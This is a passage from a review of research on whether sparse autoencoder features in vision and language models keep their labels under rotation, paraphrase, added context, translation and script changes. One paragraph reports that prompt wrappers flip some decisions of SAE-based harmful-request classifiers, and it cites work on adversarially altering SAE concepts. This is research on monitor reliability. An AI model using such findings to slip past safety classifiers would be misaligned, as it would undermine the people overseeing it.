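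However, tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, and the ten neurons left gaps at certain angles, which other neurons partly filled. It is unclear how often neuron 379 misses curves in ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and strong activations nearly always meant a curve. But most of the images classed as curves appeared to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to sorting errors and the rarity of clear curves, and they declined to calculate how many curves the neuron detects.

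They expected the project to take a week, but it took months. Nobody will do this for every feature in an SAE.

### Families of rotated features

A neuron that detects curves at one angle should stop responding when the picture turns. The labels of all ten curve detectors together give a stronger prediction, because they also imply which neuron should respond instead. A turn of about 36 degrees should pass the response from each neuron to the next. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such families in InceptionV1. Curve detectors repeat after a full turn, line detectors after a half turn, and detectors of hatched textures after a quarter turn. Other families consist of circle detectors of different sizes, detectors of the same pattern in different colours, and dog-snout detectors that face left or right.

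The connections between neurons follow the same symmetry. The weights leading into one curve detector look like a rotated copy of the weights leading into another. Later neurons can combine a family of detectors to respond regardless of angle or direction. For example, left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors feed a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way.

Olah and colleagues also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They found curve detectors and several other families like those that had formed on their own in InceptionV1. They compared the families by eye, and the new network classified images very badly, but this was still a real test of their account because they had predicted the result and could have been wrong.

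They acknowledge that natural families are imperfect, with missing members and neurons that are wired slightly differently. Exact equivariance is fragile even in networks designed for it. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) shows that changing the input size by a single pixel can make common designs only approximately equivariant to rotations and reflections. A convolutional network gets most of its translation equivariance from its design, since it reuses each filter at every position. Passing a translation test in such a network is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is right.

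### Sparse autoencoders for rotated images

If a network's activations change when a triangle rotates, an ordinary SAE may need four features for the triangle, one for each quarter turn. Each feature would fail a rotation test for the label "triangle", even though the four together track triangles.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by separating what is in the picture from how it is turned. They keep the usual sum of directions d with strengths f, but assume that rotating the picture leaves the strengths alone and changes every direction by the same matrix M:

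activation after p quarter turns ≈ f₁Mᵖd₁ + f₂Mᵖd₂ + … + fₙMᵖdₙ

Mᵖ means applying M p times. The SAE is trained to give all rotated copies of an image the same strengths, and M is fitted separately to the original network's activations.

They tested this on pictures with one simple shape in each quarter, using three kinds of network. Two were trained on these pictures and one on ordinary photographs. In all three, a learned matrix explained more than 97 percent of the variance in the rotated activations. This is a stricter form of Lenc and Vedaldi's idea, because the same matrix has to work for each successive rotation of the picture.

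To test whether the SAE features were useful, they trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a given shape, or contained it at a given position and angle. Of the SAE-based probes, those using equivariant SAEs were the most accurate in every set-up with these pictures. The equivariant SAEs also did better overall on photographs of galaxies and blood cells, although they often reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs, which suggests that SAEs shouldn't be judged by reconstruction alone. However, probes trained directly on the original activations often did better still.

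Such an SAE is trained to keep its features the same under rotation, so passing a rotation test is no longer independent evidence that a feature's label is right. An independent test would need a change that wasn't used in training.

### Changing the feature instead of the picture

Most labels for visual features refer to things for which there is no exact image transformation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. One CLIP feature, which they called "Brazil", fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fired on crashes in photographs and cartoons.

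The closest match to "Brazil" in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most were of lamps. A few hand-picked tests would have confirmed the "Brazil" label, which the top examples showed to be wrong.

The researchers then kept the picture the same and changed the feature. A classifier using CLIP's activations correctly identified the species of a blue jay in a photograph. When they suppressed a feature labelled "blue feathers", the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 made a classifier relabel a beach as earth or water, while its labels for the rest of the scene barely changed.

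Interventions like these can show that a feature affects the output, which rotating a picture can't. They are weaker evidence that the feature's label is exactly right. A feature for anything blue might have produced the same change of species, and testing with a picture of a blue car would help to rule that out. The evidence also comes from individual examples that the researchers found by hand, without failure rates.

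### What doesn't carry over to text

With images, the tester knows exactly how the input changed, but an exact change to the pixels doesn't guarantee a known effect on the concept. For example, rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, so a "six" feature should switch off while a "digit" feature stays on.

Quarter turns also form a mathematical group, which means that any two combine into another and each can be undone. Erdogan and Lucic rely on this when they apply the same matrix repeatedly. Paraphrases don't form a group. Rewording a sentence twice may shift its meaning further than rewording it once, and translating it into Finnish and back seldom restores the original words. Paraphrases also have no angle to plot, so there is no obvious equivalent of a tuning curve. The nearest textual equivalent of a quarter turn is probably exact transliteration, which replaces each letter with its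 counterpart in another script.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2009 that their score could test whether textual features are invariant to who wrote a text. The formula would work unchanged, but someone would first have to produce pairs of texts that differ only in their author.

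## Do features keep responding when the wording changes?

Features that fire strongly on a text usually fire again when someone rewords it, but features that fire weakly often don't. Rewording is one of the mildest changes a tester can make, so Karne uses features' failures to fire on English paraphrases as the baseline for their failures on translations.

### Generating new examples without a label

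One way to test a feature is to have a language model write texts that fit its label, as He and colleagues did. But if the feature doesn't fire on those texts, the problem may be the label rather than the feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by leaving out the label. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample weighted towards stronger activations.
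2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens highlighted, and ask for ten new texts that keep what the excerpts have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share that activate the feature:

sensitivity = new texts on which the feature fires ÷ all new texts

Sensitivity is 1 minus the miss rate. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", one excerpt gives the price of a Densuke watermelon, and one of the new texts is about a pregnant woman who craves watermelon. The new texts differ from the excerpts more than paraphrases would, because each has its own content. When the researchers added an automatic label to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general.

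In their main test, Tian and colleagues used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested scored well on sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. They conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6 percent. But an auditor can't easily tell which features these are, because interpretability scores and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

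Some generated texts might have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad examples. To check, annotators, including one of the researchers, compared single texts with a feature's excerpts without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79 percent "indistinguishable" from the excerpts and only one text "unrelated". They rated 83 percent of real activating excerpts "indistinguishable", and all 16 texts written for a different feature "unrelated" or "weakly related".

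The sample is small, but it makes bad writing an unlikely explanation for most of the misses. Some may still be due to a lack of context. In about 30 percent of the generated texts, at most five tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and misses were more common in those texts. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and the researchers suspect a lack of context in three of them.

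### Wider SAEs miss more

Researchers add features to an SAE's dictionary, making it wider, to find more specific concepts. Tian and colleagues measured average sensitivity in 29 SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. Adjusting for how often the features fire didn't change the trend.

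The researchers also tested smaller SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity in every type, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce the problems that come with greater width.

These averages exclude 51 percent of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79 percent in the million-feature ones. The method drops rare features, which have fewer than 15 activating excerpts, and features that stop firing on more than a tenth of their own excerpts when those are shortened. Because the second rule removes features that are sensitive to changes in context, the real difference between narrow and wide SAEs may well be larger.

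One possible cause of the decline is feature absorption. A wide SAE might have a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so the mathematics feature may learn to stay off whenever the algebra feature is on. Its label would look right, but the feature would miss texts about algebra. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a known cause of poor sensitivity, but they don't measure how much of the decline it explains.

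*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result, though by a lenient standard. It uses 500 pairs of texts for each personality trait to select features that distinguish texts showing the trait from texts showing the opposite. After a language model paraphrased all the texts, the five selected features still met the original criteria. The extraversion feature fired on 446 of the texts showing the trait and 148 of those showing the opposite. The openness feature fired on only 208 and 113, but still passed because the criteria required a difference of only 80. The features therefore still carry information about the traits after paraphrasing, but some would make poor detectors.

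### How a small shift can turn a feature off

In some SAEs, whether a feature is on depends on the scores of the other features. A TopK SAE calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how this rule affects features when the text is paraphrased. (This is a different group from the one that tested neurons in GPT-2 XL.)

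Suppose k is 3, and a tester rewords "Cholera killed thousands of people in Paris in 1832" as "In 1832, thousands of people in Paris died of cholera". The scores are invented:

| Feature | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 9.0 (on) | 8.8 (on) |
| Deaths | 6.0 (on) | 6.2 (on) |
| 19th-century France | 2.1 (on) | 1.9 (off) |
| Large numbers | 2.0 (off) | 2.2 (on) |
| Cities | 0.5 (off) | 0.6 (off) |

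The paraphrase lowers the scores for "diseases" and "19th-century France" slightly, by 0.2 each. Only "19th-century France" becomes inactive, because "large numbers" now scores higher than it does. Anyone who reads only the active features will conclude that the topic has disappeared, even though the paraphrase is still about 19th-century France.

A feature's margin is its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff. A feature with a small margin should drop out more easily when the wording changes. On the original sentence, the margins are 7.0 for "diseases", 4.0 for "deaths" and 0.1 for "19th-century France".

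To test this, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they preserved the meaning. The researchers sorted about 38,000 cases of a selected feature into eight equal groups by margin. After paraphrasing, the feature was no longer selected in 94 percent of cases in the group with the smallest margins, compared with 0.6 percent in the group with the largest.

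The features with small margins were often rare. In an SAE with 12,288 features and k set to 128, rare features, which fired on between 0.5 and 5 percent of activations, had a sensitivity of 0.585, while common features had 0.956. Nearly three quarters of the features that ever fired did so on less than 0.5 percent of activations, and the researchers left them out because there was too little data on each. Many of the specialized features that people build wide SAEs to find are probably in this untested group.

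### More active features, more misses

SAE developers often increase the width and k together. To find out which change caused the misses, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, three times each. The table shows averages across the widths. A text counts as near the cutoff if the last score kept and the first score rejected differ by less than 0.01.

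| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Changing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 features made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Tian and colleagues did find that width had an effect, but mostly in much larger SAEs. When Huang and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 9B, keeping k at 64, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

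Raising k also made the SAE better at reconstruction, the task it is trained for. At the largest width, the reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. A developer who picked the SAE with the lowest error would therefore have picked the one with the least reliable rare features.

This seems to contradict another finding by Tian and colleagues, that among SAEs of the same width, those with more features active at once have higher sensitivity. The results probably differ because the two tests start from different cases. Tian and colleagues start mostly from excerpts on which a feature fires strongly, so allowing more active features makes it easier for that feature to fire again. Huang and colleagues start from every active feature, however weakly it fires. Raising k from 32 to 128 adds up to 96 weaker features per text to their test, and the weakest features are the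 most easily lost when the wording changes.

Weak firing may also be a better explanation than the limit on active features. When k is large, the cutoff is often below zero, and the SAE turns off features with negative scores anyway, so the limit isn't what turns features off on those texts. The researchers also tested a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B that uses JumpReLU, a design that has no such limit and gives each feature its own threshold. The pattern was similar, with 62 percent of the features closest to their thresholds turning off after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5 percent of those farthest away. Removing the limit therefore wouldn't solve the problem, even though a TopK SAE can lose a feature because other features overtake it, as in the example.

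The absolute miss rates could also be quite different when someone reads features token by token, as people usually do. The SAEs were trained on the activations of single tokens, whereas the paraphrase test averaged the activations over a whole text before passing them to the SAE. Averaging makes it easy to compare texts of different lengths, but it gives the SAE a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

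### Training an SAE to keep its features on

If features drop out because their rank changes, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE to keep the ranks stable. Huang and colleagues added a second goal to the usual training. The SAE receives a text and its paraphrase, and the method notes which features are on for the original. It then looks at the features just below the cutoff for the paraphrase and combines their scores into a single number B. For each feature that was on for the original, the penalty is

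penalty = max(0, 0.01 − (score on the paraphrase − B))

The penalty is zero if the feature beats B by at least 0.01. In the example with k = 3, this kind of training would push "19th-century France" to stay ahead of the features that could replace it.

The researchers chose the settings on one set of paraphrases and tested them on paraphrases of 856 new source texts. The sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error (0.880 to 0.888) and the share of features that ever fired barely changed. The repaired SAE still lost rare features in about 44 percent of cases.

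Training the SAE to widen the gap at the cutoff worked much worse. It halved the share of texts near the cutoff, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive. Training the active features to agree across the two texts as a whole helped, but less than the rank method, with a gain of 7.1 points on the first set of paraphrases compared with 12.3.

To check whether the repaired features were simply firing on more texts of every kind, the researchers also paired each text with a paraphrase of a different text:

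| Rare features that stay on | Ordinary SAE | Repaired SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the same text | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Paraphrase of a different text | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| Difference | 23.8 points | 24.8 points |

The repaired features stay on more often for paraphrases, but most of that gain also appears for unrelated texts, so the features are hardly any better at distinguishing the two. The ordinary SAE has the same weakness, since its rare features stay on for unrelated texts almost half the time.

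The repair's effect also depends on the model. It raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on the Chinese model Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it slightly on Gemma 2 9B. The wide Qwen SAE had 74 percent of texts near the cutoff, more than GPT-2, yet its rare features were far more reliable. A high share of texts near the cutoff is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine the miss rate.

### Adding text around a sentence

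A tester can also add words around a phrase without changing the phrase itself. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tried this with adjectives in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features without removing those already active on "shovel". The researchers built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the features active on the noun.

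In artificial data made from known concepts, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this ideal, but in real language models the active features changed much more than people's sense of the concept would suggest. Bolik and colleagues also point out that a TopK SAE can't fully pass the test, because every feature that becomes active has to replace another.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, October 2026) is the broadest study of added text. Mei and Ma tested 27 public SAEs for eight models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 short prompts on 12 kinds of subject, then changed each prompt in six ways, with up to 15 variants of each change. Every variant kept one target phrase intact, and the researchers compared which features were active on the last token of that phrase.

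They measured the overlap between the two sets of active features:

overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

If each version activates 20 features and the two versions share 11, the overlap is 11 ÷ 29, or 0.38. The examples in the table are changes to the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

| Change | Example | Overlap | Original features that go off |
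|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | a sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting context | a note about bicycles, to be ignored, comes first | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" comes first | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

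Adding context or a wrapper turned off nearly half of the original features, although the phrase itself hadn't changed. Replacing a word had the smallest effect, even though it is the change most likely to alter the meaning. For example, a feature for the name "Maya" should turn off when "Maya" is replaced with "Olivia".

These percentages aren't miss rates for labels, because Mei and Ma didn't use labels and so don't know which features should have stayed on. A feature for the first sentence of a document should turn off when another sentence comes first, and one for direct instructions might reasonably turn on after a wrapper is added. Mei and Ma also count a feature as on at any activation above zero, so many of the features that turned off may have been only weakly active to begin with.

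The changes are systematic, though. In the small Pythia model, the researchers blocked attention, which passes information between tokens, to the added context. The changes caused by irrelevant context shrank to 5.5 percent of their original size, so they come mainly from the content of the added words, not from the phrase's new position. The researchers also used some variants to pick out features that changed strongly and consistently. On other variants of the same kind, these features changed in the expected direction 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for random features from the same pool. An auditor could use this method to predict which features a given prompt format will disturb.

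Mei and Ma then tested the effect on classifiers that use SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognize harmful requests. Between 4.2 and 9.5 percent of decisions changed, depending on the model and the kind of change. The classifiers still ranked harmful requests well above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It probably helps that they combine hundreds of features, which limits the effect of any one feature changing. But resetting about 20 of the consistently changing features to their original values corrected roughly 72 percent of the classifiers' errors on the changed prompts.

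The changes in these studies were not designed to fool the SAE. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can also alter which concepts an SAE appears to find, even when the model's own activations barely change.

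## Do features keep their meaning across languages and scripts?

Translating a sentence replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a stricter test of a content label than rewording. Many features pass because language models represent much of meaning and grammar the same way in different languages. But features can fire less reliably in languages and scripts that are rare on the web, and their labels don't show this.

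### Features that languages share

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers found features using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's layers compute rather than the activations themselves. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 influenced the answer enough to appear in the researchers' diagrams for all three.

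They then suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model answered with a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. This is better evidence than overlap alone, because features found in English had the expected effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features needed six times their normal strength, so they may be only part of the mechanism.

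For a broader test, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics and measured the overlap in active features between the versions, as Mei and Ma did. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while the versions shared more features in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, particularly between languages with different alphabets.

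In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that this overlap increases with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs had more features in common than the first sentences, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences had fewer in common. They think the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more text. If so, an overlap score from a single sentence understates how much two languages share in a longer document.

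Some features for grammatical concepts are also shared across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. The researchers trained probes to detect concepts such as plural number and past tense in each language, then found the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe. Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it.

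Switching off every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, close to chance. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter of them cut it to 64 percent, so a fairly small group of widely shared features accounts for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues had trained their SAEs mostly on English text, so an SAE evidently doesn't need balanced training data to find such features.

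These features are less selective than a label like "singular" suggests. The multilingual features for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6 percent. Many languages express the two together, as French does in the pronoun "il", so a feature that passes a translation test for "singular" may be responding partly to masculine gender.

### Features tied to a language or a script

Other features respond mainly to one language. To find them, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simple score:

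score = mean activation in one language − mean activation in the other languages

In ten languages, a handful of features stood out as specific to one language. Removing the top two for a language from the model's activations made its predictions much worse in that language and changed them far less in the others. These features are consistent with the evidence that languages share other features. If a feature's label is "Spanish", translating the input into Korean removes what the label describes, so the feature should turn off.

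The label still needs testing, because a "Spanish" feature could respond to Spanish words or to surrounding Spanish text. Deng and colleagues wrote sentences in one language and replaced the last noun with its equivalent in another. When Spanish words came before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish features fired more strongly on the noun, and the French and Korean features fired less strongly. The features therefore respond to the surrounding text as well as the word. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "French" would be too narrow a label.

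A feature might also respond to the alphabet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the descriptions of Bulgarian features in the first two layers mention things like single Cyrillic letters and common suffixes. Only the descriptions for deeper layers mention clauses and idioms.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features keep their meaning across scripts by converting text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters. It identified the neurons and SAE features most closely associated with each language, once for the native script and once for the romanized version. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. The overlap between the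 romanized and English sets was close to zero, so the model had not processed romanized text as English.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. The features that mark a language therefore seem to depend more on its letters and vocabulary than on its grammar.

This result doesn't count against content labels in general, because Verma and colleagues selected features that favored one language. A "diseases" feature that fired equally in every language would have been excluded. Romanization is also an imperfect test because, as Karne points out, romanized text is largely artificial and models rarely encounter it. Converting a sentence therefore changes both its script and how natural it looks. The larger models in the study could translate romanized text fairly well, so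 simple incomprehension doesn't explain the result. But the study doesn't show how features would respond to two scripts that people ordinarily use for the same language.

### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so Belgrade is either "Beograd" or "Београд". Fixed rules convert any text from one alphabet to the other without losing information.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, first tried this with 30 sentences and five Gemma models. The same sentence in the two scripts had a feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases within one language and script averaged 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording did. The overlap between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Karne concluded that SAE features capture meaning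 more than spelling. But these scores describe whole sets of features, so they can't show whether any particular label is right.

The larger study that followed uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Roughly equal numbers come from news, educational books and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Software produced the Latin version from the Cyrillic. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, which makes 3,600 texts in total.

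Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers per language then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0 percent of the English paraphrases unchanged, 90.7 percent of the Russian and 70.7 percent of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. The main Serbian results use the professional translations, so poor machine translation can't explain those results.

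Karne then compared the features active on the last token of each text, averaging over all layers of Gemma-3-27B:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
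| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, so most of the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 must come from features that respond to meaning in some form. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap reached 0.57.

Serbian Cyrillic takes about 15 percent more tokens than Serbian Latin for the same text, but differences in token count explained only 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the scripts. The four changes ranked in the same order in smaller Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the script again had the smallest effect, although the overlap was only 0.48. Overlap between languages might be lower for a more distant pair, since Russian and Serbian are both Slavic.

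### Which features Karne tested

Karne needed features that respond to content to test labels. Each feature first had to fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These differ in script, language and wording, so a feature that responds only to English spelling or Cyrillic letters should rarely qualify. The feature's Neuronpedia label also had to describe a topic or meaning. Claude Sonnet sorted the labels and rejected about a third, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Skipping this label check hardly changed the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

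Karne then checked whether each feature also fired on the same sentence's English paraphrase, Russian original, and two Serbian versions.

Karne's selection of features gives English and Russian an advantage. Every feature in the test had already fired on the English original, which the English paraphrase closely resembles. The Russian paraphrase is just as close to the Russian original. Karne used no Serbian text in the selection. Suppose a feature fires on an English sentence partly because of the phrase "infectious diseases". An English paraphrase may well keep the phrase, but the Serbian translation can't. Some of the gap between Serbian and the other languages therefore comes from how Karne chose the features, so the paper treats the cross-language gaps as upper bounds.

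They are upper bounds only for this group of features, though. The selection also excluded every content-labeled feature that fired in English but not in Russian. An auditor who picks a feature by its label in a directory doesn't know whether it would have passed that test, so its miss rate in Serbian could be higher than the ones Karne reports.

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is less biased, because Karne did not use Serbian text in the selection. Any remaining bias probably favors Cyrillic, which is also the script of Russian.

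### How often the features miss

Neuronpedia had labels for four layers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature did not fire:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 1.17 |
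| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 30.1 | 1.35 |

Karne's summary states that features miss the same meaning in Serbian "up to 4×" more often than within English. This comes from the deepest of the four layers:

30.1 ÷ 7.3 = 4.1

The ratio is correct, but it makes the problem look worse than the underlying rates do. At layer 16, the same calculation gives 1.4. Most of the increase comes from English improving with depth, since dividing the Serbian failure rate of 30.1 percent by the English rate at layer 16 would give only 2.0. Serbian's failure rate at layer 53 is also about twice Russian's. The features still fire on 70 percent of the Serbian sentences, compared with 93 percent of the English paraphrases, though that drop is serious for anyone using a feature as a detector.

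The features at layer 53 were also fairly specific. They fired on 65 percent of the Serbian Cyrillic translations and on less than 4 percent of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences. At layer 16, the features fired on about 22 percent of the unrelated sentences. The language gap may therefore be smaller at layer 16 partly because the features there are broader and fire on many texts regardless of meaning.

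The evidence for a difference between the scripts is stronger. At layer 53, the ratio is 1.35 (34.6 ÷ 25.6), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.48. Labels from Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio at that layer, 1.36. When results from the four layers were pooled, Cyrillic did worse in every group of topics. At layer 16 alone, there is no detectable difference.

Changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence can turn a feature off. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The "diseases and conditions" feature, number 8424, fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin.

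Smaller models had the same pattern. In the deepest layer tested, the average Serbian miss rate was 32.6 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 53.8 percent in Gemma-3-1B. The miss rate for English paraphrases was only 5.9 percent in the 1B model, so the Serbian rate was about nine times the English rate, rather than four. The Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio was 1.33 in the 12B model and 1.18 in the 1B model.

Karne reads features only at the last token, so a feature that fired in the middle of a sentence and then stopped counts as a miss. An auditor who scans every token might find fewer misses. A miss can also occur when the response has only weakened. At layer 31, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40 percent would turn it off completely.

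### Was the concept in the sentence?

Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92 percent of them, the label described the feature's top examples at least partly, which suggests that the labeling model worked as intended. But the missed sentence contained the labeled concept, even partly, in only 58 percent of the misses. In the rest, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that didn't contain its concept. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

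If the concept isn't there, a feature that stays off in Serbian is behaving as its label predicts, and the mistake is that it fired in the other two languages. The miss rates are therefore a good measure of how consistently features respond to translations, but a poorer measure of how often they miss the concept in their label. Multiplying 30.1 percent by 0.58 wouldn't correct for this, because nobody checked how often the concept was present when the feature fired. The check was also small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which script each feature had missed.

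Translation adds some evidence against the labels by revealing that some of them describe the features badly even in English.

### Is training data the cause?

Karne suggests that features are least reliable on the kinds of text that the model saw least often in training. Averaged across the four layers, the miss rates are 10.1 percent for English, 15.3 percent for Russian, 22.2 percent for Serbian Latin and 26.1 percent for Serbian Cyrillic. These rates rise as the text becomes less common online. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while Russian accounts for 6 to 7 percent and Serbian for about 0.2 to 0.27 percent. A 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage online at roughly 70 percent Latin and 30 percent Cyrillic.

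This is a correlation across four points, and Karne doesn't claim to have shown the cause. The web shares are stand-ins for Gemma's training data. The selection advantage would also put English and Russian ahead of Serbian, whatever the training data contained. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is therefore the best evidence, but the estimate of their shares is the weakest of the numbers. Karne's earlier paper describes the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life. If so, scarcity should produce little difference between them.

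In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and varied the share of English from 20 to 90 percent. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers responded to several languages under every mixture, and even when they left English out. Features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. Shared features can therefore form with or without a dominant language.

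But even in the most unbalanced mixture, each minority language made up 2.5 percent of the data, around ten times Serbian's share of Common Crawl. The researchers also measured how many languages a feature responds to, not how reliably it fires on a translated sentence. When they looked at why models fail in languages other than English, they found weak features in the late layers. This fits Karne's finding that the gap is widest at layer 53 of a 62-layer model. The researchers also blame tokenization, which often splits Arabic words into small fragments that the early layers have to reassemble. Tokenization might also affect the miss rates for Serbian Cyrillic, because Karne checked token counts only for the overlap scores.

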